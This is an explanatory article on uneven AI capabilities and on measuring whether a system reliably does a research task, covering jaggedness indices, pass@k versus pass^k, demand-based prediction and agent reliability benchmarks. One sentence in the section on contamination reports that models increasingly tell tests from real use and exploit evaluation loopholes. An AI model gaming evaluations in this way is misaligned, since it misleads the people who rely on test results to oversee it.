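# The jagged frontier of AI capabilities and how to tell whether a system reliably performs a research task

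## What uneven capability and reliability mean

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems are uneven. The best of them do work that few human experts could do, and they also slip on tasks that most adults finish in a minute. Researchers call this pattern jaggedness, or the jagged frontier. GPT-6 Astra, a large language model that OpenAI released in 2026, is a good example. In its launch announcement, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the company reports a score of 98% on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, the hardest level of a test built from research-grade mathematics problems. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, gave the same model puzzles such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. Each puzzle came in four slightly different versions. GPT-6 Astra got about 97% of single tries right. But the chance that it would get all four versions right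 four times running averaged only 83%, and 74% for puzzles that turn on seeing what is in an image. (These are not everyday failure rates, since the puzzles had to trip up at least one earlier model to get into the test.)

A person who can do a hard task can usually do easier ones too. For example, somebody who can prove a new theorem can count mugs. It isn't safe to assume this of an AI system, which makes it difficult to decide which parts of a research project to give it.

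### Where the term comes from

The observation is much older than current systems. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper on how to measure the phenomenon, traces it to the roboticist Hans Moravec. In 1988 Moravec noted that computers could be superhuman at some tasks while struggling with seemingly basic ones, and that high-level reasoning took less computation than low-level perception. The paper also cites GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, which could pick up complex language tasks from a few examples but was unreliable at simple arithmetic.

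Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, Ethan Mollick and colleagues introduced the term "jagged technological frontier" in a 2023 paper on an experiment with management consultants. They meant that AI does some tasks easily but cannot do others that seem about as difficult. In July 2024 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy posted a similar phrase, "jagged intelligence", for models that solve complex mathematics problems but fail what he called "very dumb problems", such as whether 9.11 or 9.9 is bigger. Mollick replied with a link to the 2023 paper, and Karpathy conceded that he might have come across it. O'Toole, who describes the exchange in *Phrase* (2026), a post to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, thinks the paper probably inspired Karpathy's phrase.

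Karpathy's phrase describes AI systems that solve hard problems but fail at silly ones. In the 2023 paper, the phrase means that a system can do one task well and fail at another that looks equally hard, which is more awkward for anyone planning work.

The term is now in official use. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls AI capabilities "jagged". Experts nominated by more than 30 countries advised on the report, which lists weak spots including counting objects in a picture, spatial reasoning, and recovering from a simple mistake partway through a long task. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a study of the company's own coding agents (AI systems that carry out multi-step programming work), uses the phrase in its subtitle. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), OpenAI estimates that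 these agents succeed without human help 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models.

The typical weak spots of AI models have been changing. *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) argues that with Anthropic's latest model, Claude Fable 5.2, jaggedness is no longer about simple errors. Mollick asked the model to recreate a notoriously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. Mollick thinks the resulting website would have taken people months, and checks found no major errors. But the first version was joyless, and the model wrote confident readings of poems without taking into account what Auden had said about them. It identified neither problem on its own. This account of lapses in taste and judgment on a long project seems right but incomplete, because simple errors persist. In the test by Kelly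 and colleagues, Claude Fable 5.2 failed about 7% of its single attempts at elementary questions.

### Jagged compared with whom

Every person and every group of people is better at some things than others, so unevenness alone cannot be what makes AI strange. Morris and colleagues call jaggedness "an inherently anthropocentric concept" because a system is jagged only where its profile of strengths and weaknesses differs from ours. A model that counted mugs perfectly and failed at research mathematics would have very uneven scores, but it would not count as jagged because most people have the same profile.

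The jaggedness index starts from a human baseline, which is the measured performance of a stated group of people on the same task under stated conditions. For each task, the calculation takes the model's score, subtracts the human average, and divides by the human standard deviation (the usual measure of how widely people's scores spread). The result is the number of standard deviations the model is above or below the human average. Each result is capped, for instance at 3 in either direction, so that one vastly superhuman score does not dominate the index. The index is the standard deviation of these capped scores across all the tasks.

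Their worked example compares two Google models from 2025. On a school mathematics competition, human entrants averaged 6.24 points with a standard deviation of 3.5, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.2, or 1.99 standard deviations above the human average. On a set of visual puzzles, people averaged 64.2% with a standard deviation of 22.8 points, and the model scored 41%, or 1.02 standard deviations below average. Its index for the two tasks is 1.5. Gemini 3 Pro, its successor, scored 2.29 and 0.47 standard deviations above the human average on the same tasks, which lowered the index to 0.91. The newer model was better at both tasks, and its performance was more even because it improved most on the visual puzzles, where the older model was weak.

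A system that was equally bad at everything, relative to people, would have an index of zero, so a zero doesn't show that a system is capable. The index also depends heavily on which people the system is compared with. In this example, the mathematics baseline comes from competition entrants, whom the paper treats as experts, while the puzzle baseline comes from a more ordinary group. If the mathematics baseline came from the general public instead, Gemini 2.5 Pro would look even more jagged. Any claim that AI fails at "easy" tasks implicitly assumes a particular group of people who find them easy.

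### Models and systems

The scores above belong to models, which are trained networks without added tools or instructions. A researcher uses a system, which consists of a particular model version, its settings, prompt and tools, any checking steps, and usually a scaffold, the software that lets a model act in steps, call tools and keep track of its work. Morris and colleagues make the same distinction between a "model layer" and a "system layer", and note that search engines, calculators and code can substantially change the performance of both models and people.

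Changing a single setting can make a large difference to reliability. On the elementary puzzles of *Humanity's First Exam*, Claude Sonnet 5.5's average chance of getting all sixteen tries at a puzzle right was 35% with low reasoning effort and 68% with the maximum, using the same network. So a question like "can Claude screen abstracts?" has no definite answer until someone specifies the version, the instructions, the settings, and the checks that follow.

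From here on, a system's reliability on a stated task means how consistently it does that task correctly across repeated runs and the usual range of inputs.

### Grading one run

Screening abstracts is a convenient example because it is real research work and each decision is a plain yes or no. In a systematic review, researchers try to find and weigh all the research on one question. They search the databases, get back perhaps a thousand abstracts, and have to decide which studies belong in the review. Suppose they let a system make these decisions.

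Grading the system requires a reference standard, a set of answers to compare with the system's. Here that could be the decisions of two experienced reviewers who screened the same thousand abstracts and settled their disagreements. Suppose the reviewers judged 50 abstracts relevant, and the system flags 60, including 45 of those 50.

Recall is the share of relevant items that the system finds, here 45 out of 50, or 90%. Precision is the share of flagged items that are relevant, here 45 out of 60, or 75%. Recall usually matters more in this kind of work, because a wrongly flagged abstract takes someone only a few minutes to read, whereas a missed study is left out of the review without anyone noticing. Accuracy would be misleading here. The system made 20 mistakes in a thousand decisions (five misses and fifteen false alarms), which makes it 98% accurate, but a system that flagged nothing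 would be 95% accurate and find none of the relevant studies.

Reference standards also contain errors. If two of the fifteen false alarms turn out to be relevant studies that both reviewers missed, precision rises to 78% and recall rises slightly, even though the system's decisions haven't changed. A grader who always sides with the reference standard will sometimes mark the system's better answer wrong.

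Many systems can also state how confident they are, and the usefulness of that confidence depends on two separate properties, calibration and discrimination. A system is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches the share of its answers that are right, so that about 80% of the decisions it makes with 80% confidence are correct. Discrimination is how well stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. A system can have either property without the other. Suppose the screening system reports 98% confidence in each of its thousand decisions, and 980 of them are right. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help anyone find the 20 mistakes. Now suppose it reports 70% confidence in the 980 correct decisions and 60% in the 20 wrong ones. It is poorly calibrated, because it is right far more often than its stated confidence implies, but a reviewer can catch every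 error by rereading only the 20 abstracts with confidence below 65%. Discrimination is therefore more valuable than calibration to someone with limited time to check.

### Once, or every time

All of these figures come from a single run. The same system may give a different answer to the same abstract on another run, because language models normally generate text partly at random. A claim about what a system can do can therefore mean two quite different things.

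The generous claim is that it can succeed. pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task is correct. The strict claim is that it does succeed, every time, and pass^k is the chance that all k attempts are correct. If a system gets an item right with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ and pass^k = pᵏ.

With one attempt, both formulas give p, the single-try accuracy, also called pass@1. As k grows, pass@k rises towards 100% and pass^k falls towards 0%, unless p is 0 or 1.

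Testers can't observe p directly, so they estimate both quantities from a limited number of runs. Kelly and colleagues ran each question six times and calculated the results of drawing four of those runs at random. If five of the six runs were right, any four must include a correct one, so the estimate of pass@4 is 100%. Only 5 of the 15 ways to draw four runs leave out the wrong one, so the estimate of pass^4 is 5/15, or 33%, which is 67 percentage points lower.

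Which measure matters depends on how easy it is to recognise a right answer. If a computer can verify each attempt, as it can with a formal proof, a user can generate many attempts and keep one that passes, so pass@k is the relevant number. In abstract screening, someone has to read the abstract to know whether the system judged it correctly, and that reading is the work the system was supposed to save. For this task, pass^k is closer to what the user needs.

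Averages over many items also hide whether a system always fails on the same items or occasionally fails on any of them. Two systems might screen the same ten abstracts, each with an average accuracy of 90%. The patchy system is always right on nine of them and always wrong on the tenth. The flaky system makes errors at random, with a 90% chance of being right on each abstract.

| | Patchy system | Flaky system |
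|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy on one try | 90% | 90% |
| Average pass@4 | 90% | 99.99% |
| Average pass^4 | 90% | 66% |
| Chance of a run with all ten right | 0% | 35% |
| Average accuracy, majority vote of three runs | 90% | 97% |

The patchy system has a pass^4 of 100% on nine abstracts and zero on one, which averages to 90%. The flaky system has a pass^4 of 0.9⁴, or about 66%, on each abstract. Both have an ordinary accuracy of 90%, so that score doesn't distinguish them, and pass@4 makes the flaky system look nearly perfect.

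The two call for different handling. A user who tests the patchy system against a reference standard can find the abstract it gets wrong and work out what sets it apart, perhaps that it is the only one in German. People can then screen the German abstracts and leave the rest to the system, which handles them without error. This works only if the bad item has a recognisable feature. If it looks like all the others, the user knows that the system fails on some abstracts but can't predict which ones. Running the patchy system again doesn't help, because it repeats the same wrong answer each time, and a user could mistake that consistency for correctness.

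The flaky system could get any abstract wrong on a given run, so its errors can't be mapped and somebody has to check every abstract. If the errors are independent, a majority vote over three runs raises accuracy to 97%, at three times the cost, but a reviewer still can't safely skip any abstract.

Real models have both consistent and intermittent failures. Across the 18 models that Kelly and colleagues compared, roughly half of the shortfall on their strictest measure came from questions that a model failed on all six runs, and half from questions it failed on only some. A user should therefore expect to need to know which areas a model does badly in, and to do some checking outside those areas.

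A model's general ranking does not show whether it can do a particular research task, or do it reliably. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on actual work tasks from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, including the two that lead Epoch's own index of overall capability. A researcher with a thousand abstracts to screen or a dataset to check needs to know what evidence would justify giving that particular task to a model, which an index of overall capability does not show.

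## How uneven current systems are across tasks

Most published evidence about AI capability comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions that can be run on any model. A benchmark covering many kinds of task shows how uneven a model is and roughly where it is weak. It is much less useful for predicting how well the model will do a particular job, such as screening a thousand abstracts, largely because of how people build benchmarks.

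### What the jaggedness index can and cannot measure

In the two-task example of Morris and colleagues, the jaggedness index fell from 1.5 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.91 for Gemini 3 Pro. With only two tasks, the index is half the distance between the two scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1.99 in mathematics and −1.02 on visual puzzles, a gap of 3.01, which gives an index of about 1.5. The fall in the index is therefore based on only one mathematics competition and one set of puzzles. Morris and colleagues offer the figures only to illustrate the method, and leave the measurement of real models to later work.

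Adding more tasks doesn't necessarily fix this, because the index depends on the mix of tasks. Suppose Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1.99 on each of nine mathematical tasks and −1.02 on one visual task. If p is the share of tasks that are mathematical, the index is 3.01 × √(p(1 − p)), which is 0.90 in this case. Gemini 2.5 Pro would then look about as even as the newer model, although it would be just as bad at visual puzzles as before.

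No list of tasks is neutral. Morris and colleagues discuss three options. A list of human cognitive abilities, such as memory and reasoning, has a manageable ten to twenty categories, but a high score on a memory test may not mean good performance in practical work. A list of practical skills, such as coding and writing, is easier for users to interpret, but one occupational database has about 14,000 skills, so any short selection will be somewhat arbitrary. A list based on what people currently use AI for will always lag behind what AI can do.

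Replacing the competition entrants in the mathematics baseline with ordinary adults could change the index just as much. Suppose ordinary adults averaged 1 point on the same paper, with a standard deviation of 1.5 (these numbers are invented). Both models would be more than seven standard deviations above average, so the cap would reduce both scores to 3. The indices would then be 2.0 and 1.3, even though the models' answers were the same. The cap would also hide the newer model's improvement in mathematics.

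An index like this could help track successive models on a fixed set of tasks with a fixed baseline. The separate task scores are more useful for deciding what to delegate, because the index doesn't show which tasks a model is weak at.

### Humanity's First Exam

Kelly and colleagues' elementary puzzles provide that kind of detail for current models. The researchers started with widely shared social media posts about silly AI failures, grouped the failures under 23 skills, and wrote new questions for each. A question had to be easy to explain, solvable without expertise, and surprising for a leading model to get wrong. At least one of five then-current models also had to fail it at least once in four tries.

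The researchers then wrote variants of each question, changing names, wording or layout but keeping the logic, and kept only variants that at least one of seven models answered incorrectly. They also had four people attempt each original question with pen and paper, without calculators or web search, and dropped any question that fewer than three people solved. After a further check for ambiguity, 136 families of four prompts remained (544 in total), covering 20 skills. About 58% of the prompts include an image.

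Eighteen models answered every prompt six times, without tools. The top five got between 96% and 98% of single attempts right. The strictest measure was the chance of getting all sixteen attempts at a prompt family right (four runs on each of four prompts). On that measure, the top five averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon to 92.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra. The weakest of the 18, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, scored 18.6%. Yet almost every model solved at least one prompt in almost every family at least once.

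Accuracy inevitably falls somewhat when a system has to be right sixteen times in a row instead of once. If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors were scattered at random, its single-try accuracy of 97.8% would give it only about a 70% chance of sixteen correct answers in a row. It does much better because its errors are concentrated in a few prompts that it gets wrong almost every time, which makes it close to the patchy system described earlier. GPT-6 Luna, a smaller model, is far flakier. It has an 85% chance of getting a prompt right at least once in four tries, but a 61% chance of getting it right all four times.

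The profile also differs between models. The table gives the chance of getting all sixteen attempts right in each of the four broad categories, for five of the models.

| Model | Mathematics and symbols | Reasoning and language | Space and position | Vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 98% | 89% | 90% | 90% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 98% | 84% | 73% | 70% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 83% | 83% | 74% | 62% |
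| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 93% | 84% | 62% | 48% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 30% | 52% | 9% | 21% |

GPT-6.2 Astra is fairly even across tasks, while Gemini 4 Hydrogen is nearly as good at symbolic tasks but fails about half the vision families. Small differences in the table mean little because the samples are small. The reasoning and language category has only 18 families, and GPT-6.2 Astra's score of 89% there has a 95% confidence interval of 72% to 100%.

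About 73% of all wrong answers were errors of visual perception. The commonest were misjudging a position, direction or path in an image (31% of wrong answers) and miscounting objects (23%). The heavy use of images in the test explains part of this, but the models were also less accurate on the image prompts. Extra reasoning did little to help. When Kelly and colleagues turned Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort down from high to low, its score on mathematical and symbolic families fell from 98% to 55%, whereas its vision score fell only from 70% to 67%. A model that misreads a picture at the start presumably gains little from thinking longer about what it misread. (Another AI model assigned the causes of the errors. A second one, repeating the exercise, agreed on 84% of cases.)

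Even category scores are too coarse to show how uneven the models are. Among the top twelve models, 61% to 85% of the families with any failure had only one prompt of the four that the model failed, and it solved the other three on every run. In one spatial family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant but rarely failed the other three. So a user who knows that a model is weak at spatial reasoning still can't tell which spatial questions it will get wrong, and it may fail a question that looks almost identical to one it solved.

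### Do models find the same things hard as people do?

In this test, the skills that people found hard were mostly not the ones that models found hard. People were most accurate on the vision questions (84%) and least accurate on the mathematical and symbolic ones (76%). The models were least accurate on vision (83%) and most accurate on mathematics and symbols (98%). Across 19 of the finer skill categories, the rank correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64, where −1 would mean exactly opposite rankings and 0 would mean no relationship. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. Counting objects and reading text in images were among the easiest skills for people and among the hardest for the models.

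Part of this reversal may come from the way Kelly and colleagues chose the questions. Models rarely fail short logic puzzles, so a puzzle written to make them fail may have to be convoluted, which makes it harder for people too. A cluttered picture, however, can make a model fail while remaining easy for people. This difference would lower the correlation even if ordinary questions showed no such pattern. The human figures also cover all 315 candidate questions, while the model figures cover only the 136 that were kept. The correlation is good evidence that human difficulty is a poor guide to model difficulty on questions like these, but weaker evidence that questions harder for people are generally easier for models.

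Within the final set, the models did no better on questions that all four people had solved (89% on average) than on those that only three had solved (93%), which supports the more modest conclusion.

The test does not show that people are more reliable than the best models at simple questions. Single human raters scored 90.8% on the 136 retained questions, and 12 of the 18 models had a higher single-try accuracy than that across the full set of prompts. The human score is also somewhat inflated, because the researchers used the same human answers to decide which questions to keep. On all 315 candidate questions, people scored 80.3%. Their mistakes were mostly slips, such as leaving out a letter when listing the capitals in a sentence. The raters were not asked to answer the same question repeatedly or to attempt the variants, so there is no human figure to compare with the models' sixteen-attempt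 scores.

Two other features of the test limit what its results imply for research work. First, the researchers selected prompts that a model had already failed. Sixteen of the 18 models came out after the question writing had finished, but many are successors of the models used for selection and may share their weaknesses. The researchers also used answers from some of the 18 in the final audit and in choosing which variant to drop from each family. Where the audit had flagged no variant, they dropped one that models usually got right, which made the test slightly harder. Second, the models could not use tools. A system that can run code would count capital letters perfectly, and one that can crop and enlarge images might misread fewer of them. The results show where the models are weak without tools, and a researcher's own system may make up for some of those weaknesses but not others.

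### Predicting success from what a task demands

*Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (Prunty, Tešić and colleagues, 2026) compares an average score to knowing that a high jumper clears 85% of attempts without knowing how high the bar was. The paper argues for measuring the height instead. If researchers knew how much of each ability a question requires, and how much of it a model has, they could predict the model's result on questions that nobody has tried.

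The most developed version of this idea comes from Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026), in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*. They wrote rubrics for 18 scales, each running from 0 (the question doesn't require this at all) to 5 and above. Eleven scales cover general capabilities such as logical reasoning and verbal comprehension, and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two cover how unusual a question is and how much material it contains, which also make it harder. A separate measure covers how easily someone could guess the answer, since a multiple-choice question is easier than an open one with the same content. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, and its ratings agreed closely with a small human panel's.

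A model's ability on a scale is roughly the level at which it gets half the questions right. The calculation for each level uses only questions whose other demands are no higher, so that those demands don't interfere. One small model from the Chinese company DeepSeek had an ability of 4.5 in quantitative reasoning and 4.3 in logical reasoning. It got 90.5% of the questions right on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems that typically require only level 2 in quantitative reasoning and level 1 in logical reasoning. On the hard version of OlymMATH, a set of olympiad problems where the demands are around 4 or 5, it got 13.3%. Both benchmarks are supposed to test mathematical reasoning, but the scales show that OlymMATH requires much more of it, which explains the gap between the scores.

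For each of 15 AI models, Zhou and colleagues trained a simple statistical model to predict from a question's demand ratings whether the AI model would answer it correctly. They measured the predictions by the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the chance that a question the AI model got right receives a higher predicted probability of success than one it got wrong. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. Using the AI model's benchmark average as the prediction also gives 0.5, because it assigns every question the same probability.

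| Questions to predict | Demand ratings | Language model trained on the question text |
|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Tasks left out of the training data | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Whole benchmarks left out | 0.75 | 0.69 |

Predictions based on the demand ratings worsened less on unfamiliar material than the rival method's did, which suggests that the ratings capture something general about difficulty. The probabilities predicted from the ratings were also well calibrated, with an average error of about 4 percentage points on unseen benchmarks.

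Still, an AUROC of 0.75 is modest for someone hoping to save checking time. Suppose a system gets 100 of 1,000 items wrong and a reviewer rechecks the 200 with the lowest predicted chance of success. If the predictions for right and wrong items follow bell curves of equal width, the reviewer would find about half of the errors at an AUROC of 0.75 and nearly two-thirds at 0.84. Both are much better than the fifth that a random recheck would find, but many errors would remain in the unchecked items.

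The average also hides a worrying gap between models. In the 2025 preprint of the study, Zhou and colleagues report an AUROC on unseen benchmarks of 0.83 for GPT-4o but only 0.71 for o1, a stronger reasoning model. They attribute this partly to a shortage of questions hard enough for the strongest models. All 15 models in the study are now old, and today's models would presumably find the same questions even easier, so the method needs harder questions before anyone can assume that it predicts their failures as well.

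*From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) compares the demand levels with estimated success rates for the world's population and finds that the steps between levels are uneven. On some scales, success rates collapse from level 2 to level 3, while on verbal comprehension they barely change as the level rises. A model that scores 4 on one scale and 3 on another is therefore not necessarily better at the first by human standards. The scales can still be useful for prediction, since a statistical model can learn how much each step matters, but a chart of the scores does not directly show how jagged a model's capabilities are.

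*Model or Scaffold?* (2026) analyses 166 runs of coding agents, estimating the difficulty of each task and the contributions of the model and the scaffold. For agents whose results were not used in the estimates, it predicted which tasks they would solve with an AUROC of 0.92, but ranking the tasks by how often other agents had solved them did equally well. Knowing the particular agent helped to predict its overall score, but not which tasks it would fail. Such predictions can identify tasks that are hard for AI generally, but not the gaps peculiar to one system that make jaggedness a problem. The demand-based method uses each AI model's own results, so it could in principle find such gaps, but much of its success may also come from telling easy questions from hard ones.

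Choosing between models for an unfamiliar kind of work is even harder. *You're Hired* (2026) tested three selectors, programs that learn from past behaviour which models to use, on two kinds of question that were new to the selectors. One beat random choice in every setting. The other two beat it in some settings and did worse in others, although the differences were often small enough to be due to chance.

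Prunty and colleagues have tried to extend the demand-based approach to ordinary jobs. They profiled six AI systems on about 19,500 benchmark questions. They also asked 410 employees in six areas of work to name the five capabilities that mattered most for each of their main activities, and to divide 100 points among those capabilities. They combined these profiles and points into a suitability score for each system and activity. The design is appealing because employees describe their own work, which they know well, and don't have to guess what an AI system can do.

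The suitability score is comparative, not a probability of success. Because it is a weighted average of capabilities, strength in one can partly make up for weakness in another, and the score doesn't show whether the system reaches the minimum that a task requires. This could seriously mislead researchers. A system that often misreads tables in scanned papers is of little use for extracting data from them, but excellent knowledge and reasoning could still raise its score. The questions are also fairly easy by the researchers' own ratings. None reached the top demand level on any capability, and 97% were at level 1 or 2 for language. Prunty and colleagues recommend using the scores to choose which tasks to pilot, and say that a pilot is still necessary.

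### What broad tests miss about a particular task

Construct validity is the extent to which a test measures what it is supposed to measure. Zhou and colleagues checked 20 benchmarks for it using two rules. A benchmark's questions should demand a fair amount of the ability it claims to measure, at a range of levels, and they should demand little of anything else. No benchmark satisfied both rules. MedCalcBench, for instance, is meant to test medical calculation, but the ability whose demand varied most usefully across its questions was attention, the ability to find the relevant details in a long patient note. The thresholds are a matter of judgment, and a language model did the rating, so another team might have passed a few of the benchmarks. But a user who picks a model for its "medical calculation" score could easily be picking the one that is best at scanning text.

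A high score can also come from contamination, where test questions or answers are in a model's training data or accessible to it during the test. SWE-bench, a widely used coding benchmark, asks models to fix real bugs reported in public software projects. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, a review by Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), reports that models can often name the faulty file from the bug report alone, and do so far more often for projects in the benchmark than for others, probably because they have memorised parts of those projects. The review also cites estimates that leaked solutions and weak tests inflated success rates on the benchmark severalfold. Kelly and colleagues keep 432 of their 544 prompts private to guard against contamination.

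Contamination is a particular concern for literature work. If a benchmark takes its correct answers from published systematic reviews, a model may have been trained on those reviews, including their lists of relevant studies. Its score could then be much higher than its performance on a new review, which has no such list yet. Keeping a benchmark secret doesn't solve every such problem. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations.

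Errors in the answer key distort scores in the other direction. Margondai and colleagues cite an estimate that 6.5% of the questions in MMLU, a popular test of general knowledge, have faulty reference answers or similar errors. Leading models score above 90% on MMLU, so this error rate can be as large as the differences between their scores.

Even when a benchmark has valid questions, no contamination and a perfect answer key, its items may differ from the ones a researcher has. Suppose a system judges 98% of short, clearly written abstracts correctly and 80% of long or badly structured ones. It scores 96% on a benchmark where nine in ten abstracts are the easy kind. In a field where six in ten are the difficult kind, it scores 87% and makes errors more than three times as often. Both scores are correct, but only the second is relevant to a researcher in that field.

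A broad benchmark usually has too few items of any one kind to correct for this. A researcher who wants a system to read values off published graphs might look at the graph and chart questions in *Humanity's First Exam*, which are about its closest match to that task. These 28 questions, in seven families, use simple charts that most people can read in about a minute. A good score would be mildly encouraging, but it wouldn't establish that the system can recover data points from a crowded scatter plot with a logarithmic axis. Testing the system on a few dozen such plots whose underlying data are available would be far more informative.

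## How consistent systems are when a task is repeated or reworded

Even when a researcher tests a system on their own scatter plots, a single reading of each plot doesn't show which ones the system always reads correctly and which it happened to get right that time. It also doesn't show whether the system would do as well if a colleague worded the instructions differently. Testers have to repeat the task and vary the wording to find out.

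In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The models worked as agents, taking each task in steps and using tools. One of the two benchmarks, GAIA, has 165 general assistant tasks that involve browsing the web, handling files and combining several pieces of information. The other, τ-bench, simulates an airline's customer service desk, where the agent talks to customers and changes or refunds their bookings.

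τ-bench has 50 airline tasks, but Cuadron and colleagues had found in 2025 that 24 of them were faulty, with wrong reference answers or ambiguous instructions. Rabanser and colleagues therefore used only the other 26. When they compared the two versions, accuracy was higher on the clean tasks, and the agents' confidence looked better calibrated. This makes sense, because an agent that solves a task and is rightly confident will look overconfident if the answer key is wrong. Consistency didn't reliably improve, perhaps because a good agent fails a task with a wrong answer key every time, which counts as consistent.

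### Four dimensions of reliability

The paper takes its four dimensions of reliability (consistency, robustness, predictability and safety) from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, where engineers have long had to show that equipment is dependable.

An agent is consistent if it gets the same result when it repeats a task under the same conditions. In the study, each agent attempted every task five times. If p is the share of runs in which the agent succeeded at a task, its outcome consistency on that task is (2p − 1)², and its overall outcome consistency is the average over all tasks. An agent that correctly grants a refund on three runs out of five has p = 0.6 and scores (1.2 − 1)² = 0.04. Four successes would give 0.36, and five would give 1.

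This measure distinguishes the patchy and flaky screening systems described earlier, which are both 90% accurate. The patchy system scores 1 because its result on each abstract never changes. With enough runs, the flaky system scores 0.8², or 0.64.

A high consistency score doesn't necessarily mean that an agent performs a task well, because an agent that fails every time also scores 1. With only five runs, very erratic agents also score slightly higher than they should. An agent that succeeds at random half the time should score 0, but five runs can't split evenly, and its average score would be 0.2.

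The researchers also measured whether an agent took the same kinds of steps on each run, whether it took them in the same order, and how much its costs varied. These measures matter more to someone who has to audit or budget for the work than to someone who only needs the right answer.

Robustness is how well an agent copes with changes that shouldn't matter. The researchers used GPT-4o to write five paraphrases of each task's instructions, then divided each agent's accuracy on the paraphrases by its original accuracy, capping the result at 1. An agent whose accuracy drops from 80% to 72% scores 0.9. They calculated similar ratios after injecting faults, such as tool errors and failed logins, with a probability of 20%, and after changing details like date formats and field names. Because these ratios compare averages, an agent that fails ten tasks because of the new wording but solves ten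 others because of it still gets a perfect score.

Predictability is whether an agent's stated confidence shows when it is likely to be wrong. Each agent rated its own confidence after finishing a task. The researchers measured calibration and discrimination separately, then used a version of the Brier score to reflect both. This score is 1 minus the average squared difference between confidence and result, where a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0. If two agents each succeed at 70% of their tasks, one that always reports 70% confidence scores 0.79. One that reports 95% when it is right and 30% when it is wrong scores 0.97, and is far more useful to someone deciding what to check.

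Safety here refers only to how often an agent breaks a stated rule, such as a requirement to verify a customer's identity, and how much harm results. A language model judged the violations. The score is 1 minus the product of the violation rate and the average severity, so an agent that does the worst kind of harm in 1% of its tasks still scores 0.99. The researchers therefore report safety separately and average only the other three dimensions into their overall reliability score.

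### What changed over 24 months

Overall reliability improved only slightly across 24 months of model releases, while accuracy rose much more. The reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that GAIA's open-ended tasks give agents more ways to go wrong, though they can't rule out other explanations.

Outcome consistency was low for all the models, and agents that could solve a task often failed it on another run. They tended to take the same kinds of actions on each run but in a different order. Runs varied even though the researchers had set the temperature, which controls how random a model's text is, to zero where possible. Some variation remains at that setting because rounding errors in the calculations depend on factors such as server load. Agents running at ordinary settings may be even less consistent.

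Rewording the instructions caused agents more trouble than technical faults did. Most agents did nearly as well with injected faults and changed formats as without them. Their sensitivity to paraphrases varied widely, and the newest models were generally only modestly better. In a research team, a result obtained with one person's prompt may therefore not hold for a colleague's version of the same request.

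Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, and Anthropic's Claude models did particularly well. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the most recent models were worse than their predecessors. A newer model's stated confidence may therefore match its overall success rate but do little to help a user find its mistakes.

Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, and sometimes less. The paper suggests that larger models vary more from run to run because they have several ways of solving a problem. But the formula could also produce some of this pattern. A small model that fails a hard task on all five runs scores 1 for consistency, while a larger model that solves it on three of the five scores 0.04, although the larger model is clearly better at the task. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering,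 were generally more reliable than others, but their reliability improved less than their accuracy.

These results come from only two benchmarks, one of them very small, each run with a single scaffold. Another scaffold, especially one that checks the agent's work, could give quite different results.

### Does reliability follow from capability?

Rabanser and colleagues argue that developers should measure reliability separately from capability and work on it directly, because reliability improved slowly in their results and accuracy doesn't distinguish a system that consistently fails certain tasks from one that succeeds only some of the time on the same task.

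The paper also considers the objection that improving capability should be enough to make models reliable. A model that always succeeds is automatically consistent, and it can be perfectly calibrated by reporting 100% confidence every time. The paper accepts this argument for a perfectly accurate model, but replies that the case has little practical importance because current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks and people keep designing harder benchmarks as models improve.

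Results from newer models support the objection more than this reply suggests. *Humanity's First Exam* showed that the best current models get all sixteen attempts right on most of its elementary puzzles, while weaker models do this much less often. However, this compares models on one test and doesn't show a trend over time. The puzzles are also short, so a model has fewer chances to make a mistake than an agent does on GAIA.

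The two findings are compatible because outcome consistency and the chance of being right every time can change by very different amounts. Suppose an old model always solves two tasks out of ten, always fails six, and solves the remaining two half the time. A new model always solves six, always fails two, and solves the remaining two half the time. Outcome consistency is 0.8 for both models, but the average chance of solving a task five times in a row (pass^5) rises from about 21% to about 61%.

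Greater capability seems to make models more reliable on tasks well within their ability, but it helps less with tasks at the edge of that ability, where success varies from run to run. Since people tend to give better models harder work, much real use will probably stay near that edge.

### How errors accumulate over long tasks

A small error rate at each step can ruin a long task. If a task has n steps that must all be right, and each has an independent chance p of being right, the chance of completing the whole task is pⁿ. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a 20-step task 82% of the time, but at 95% per step, its completion rate falls to 36%.

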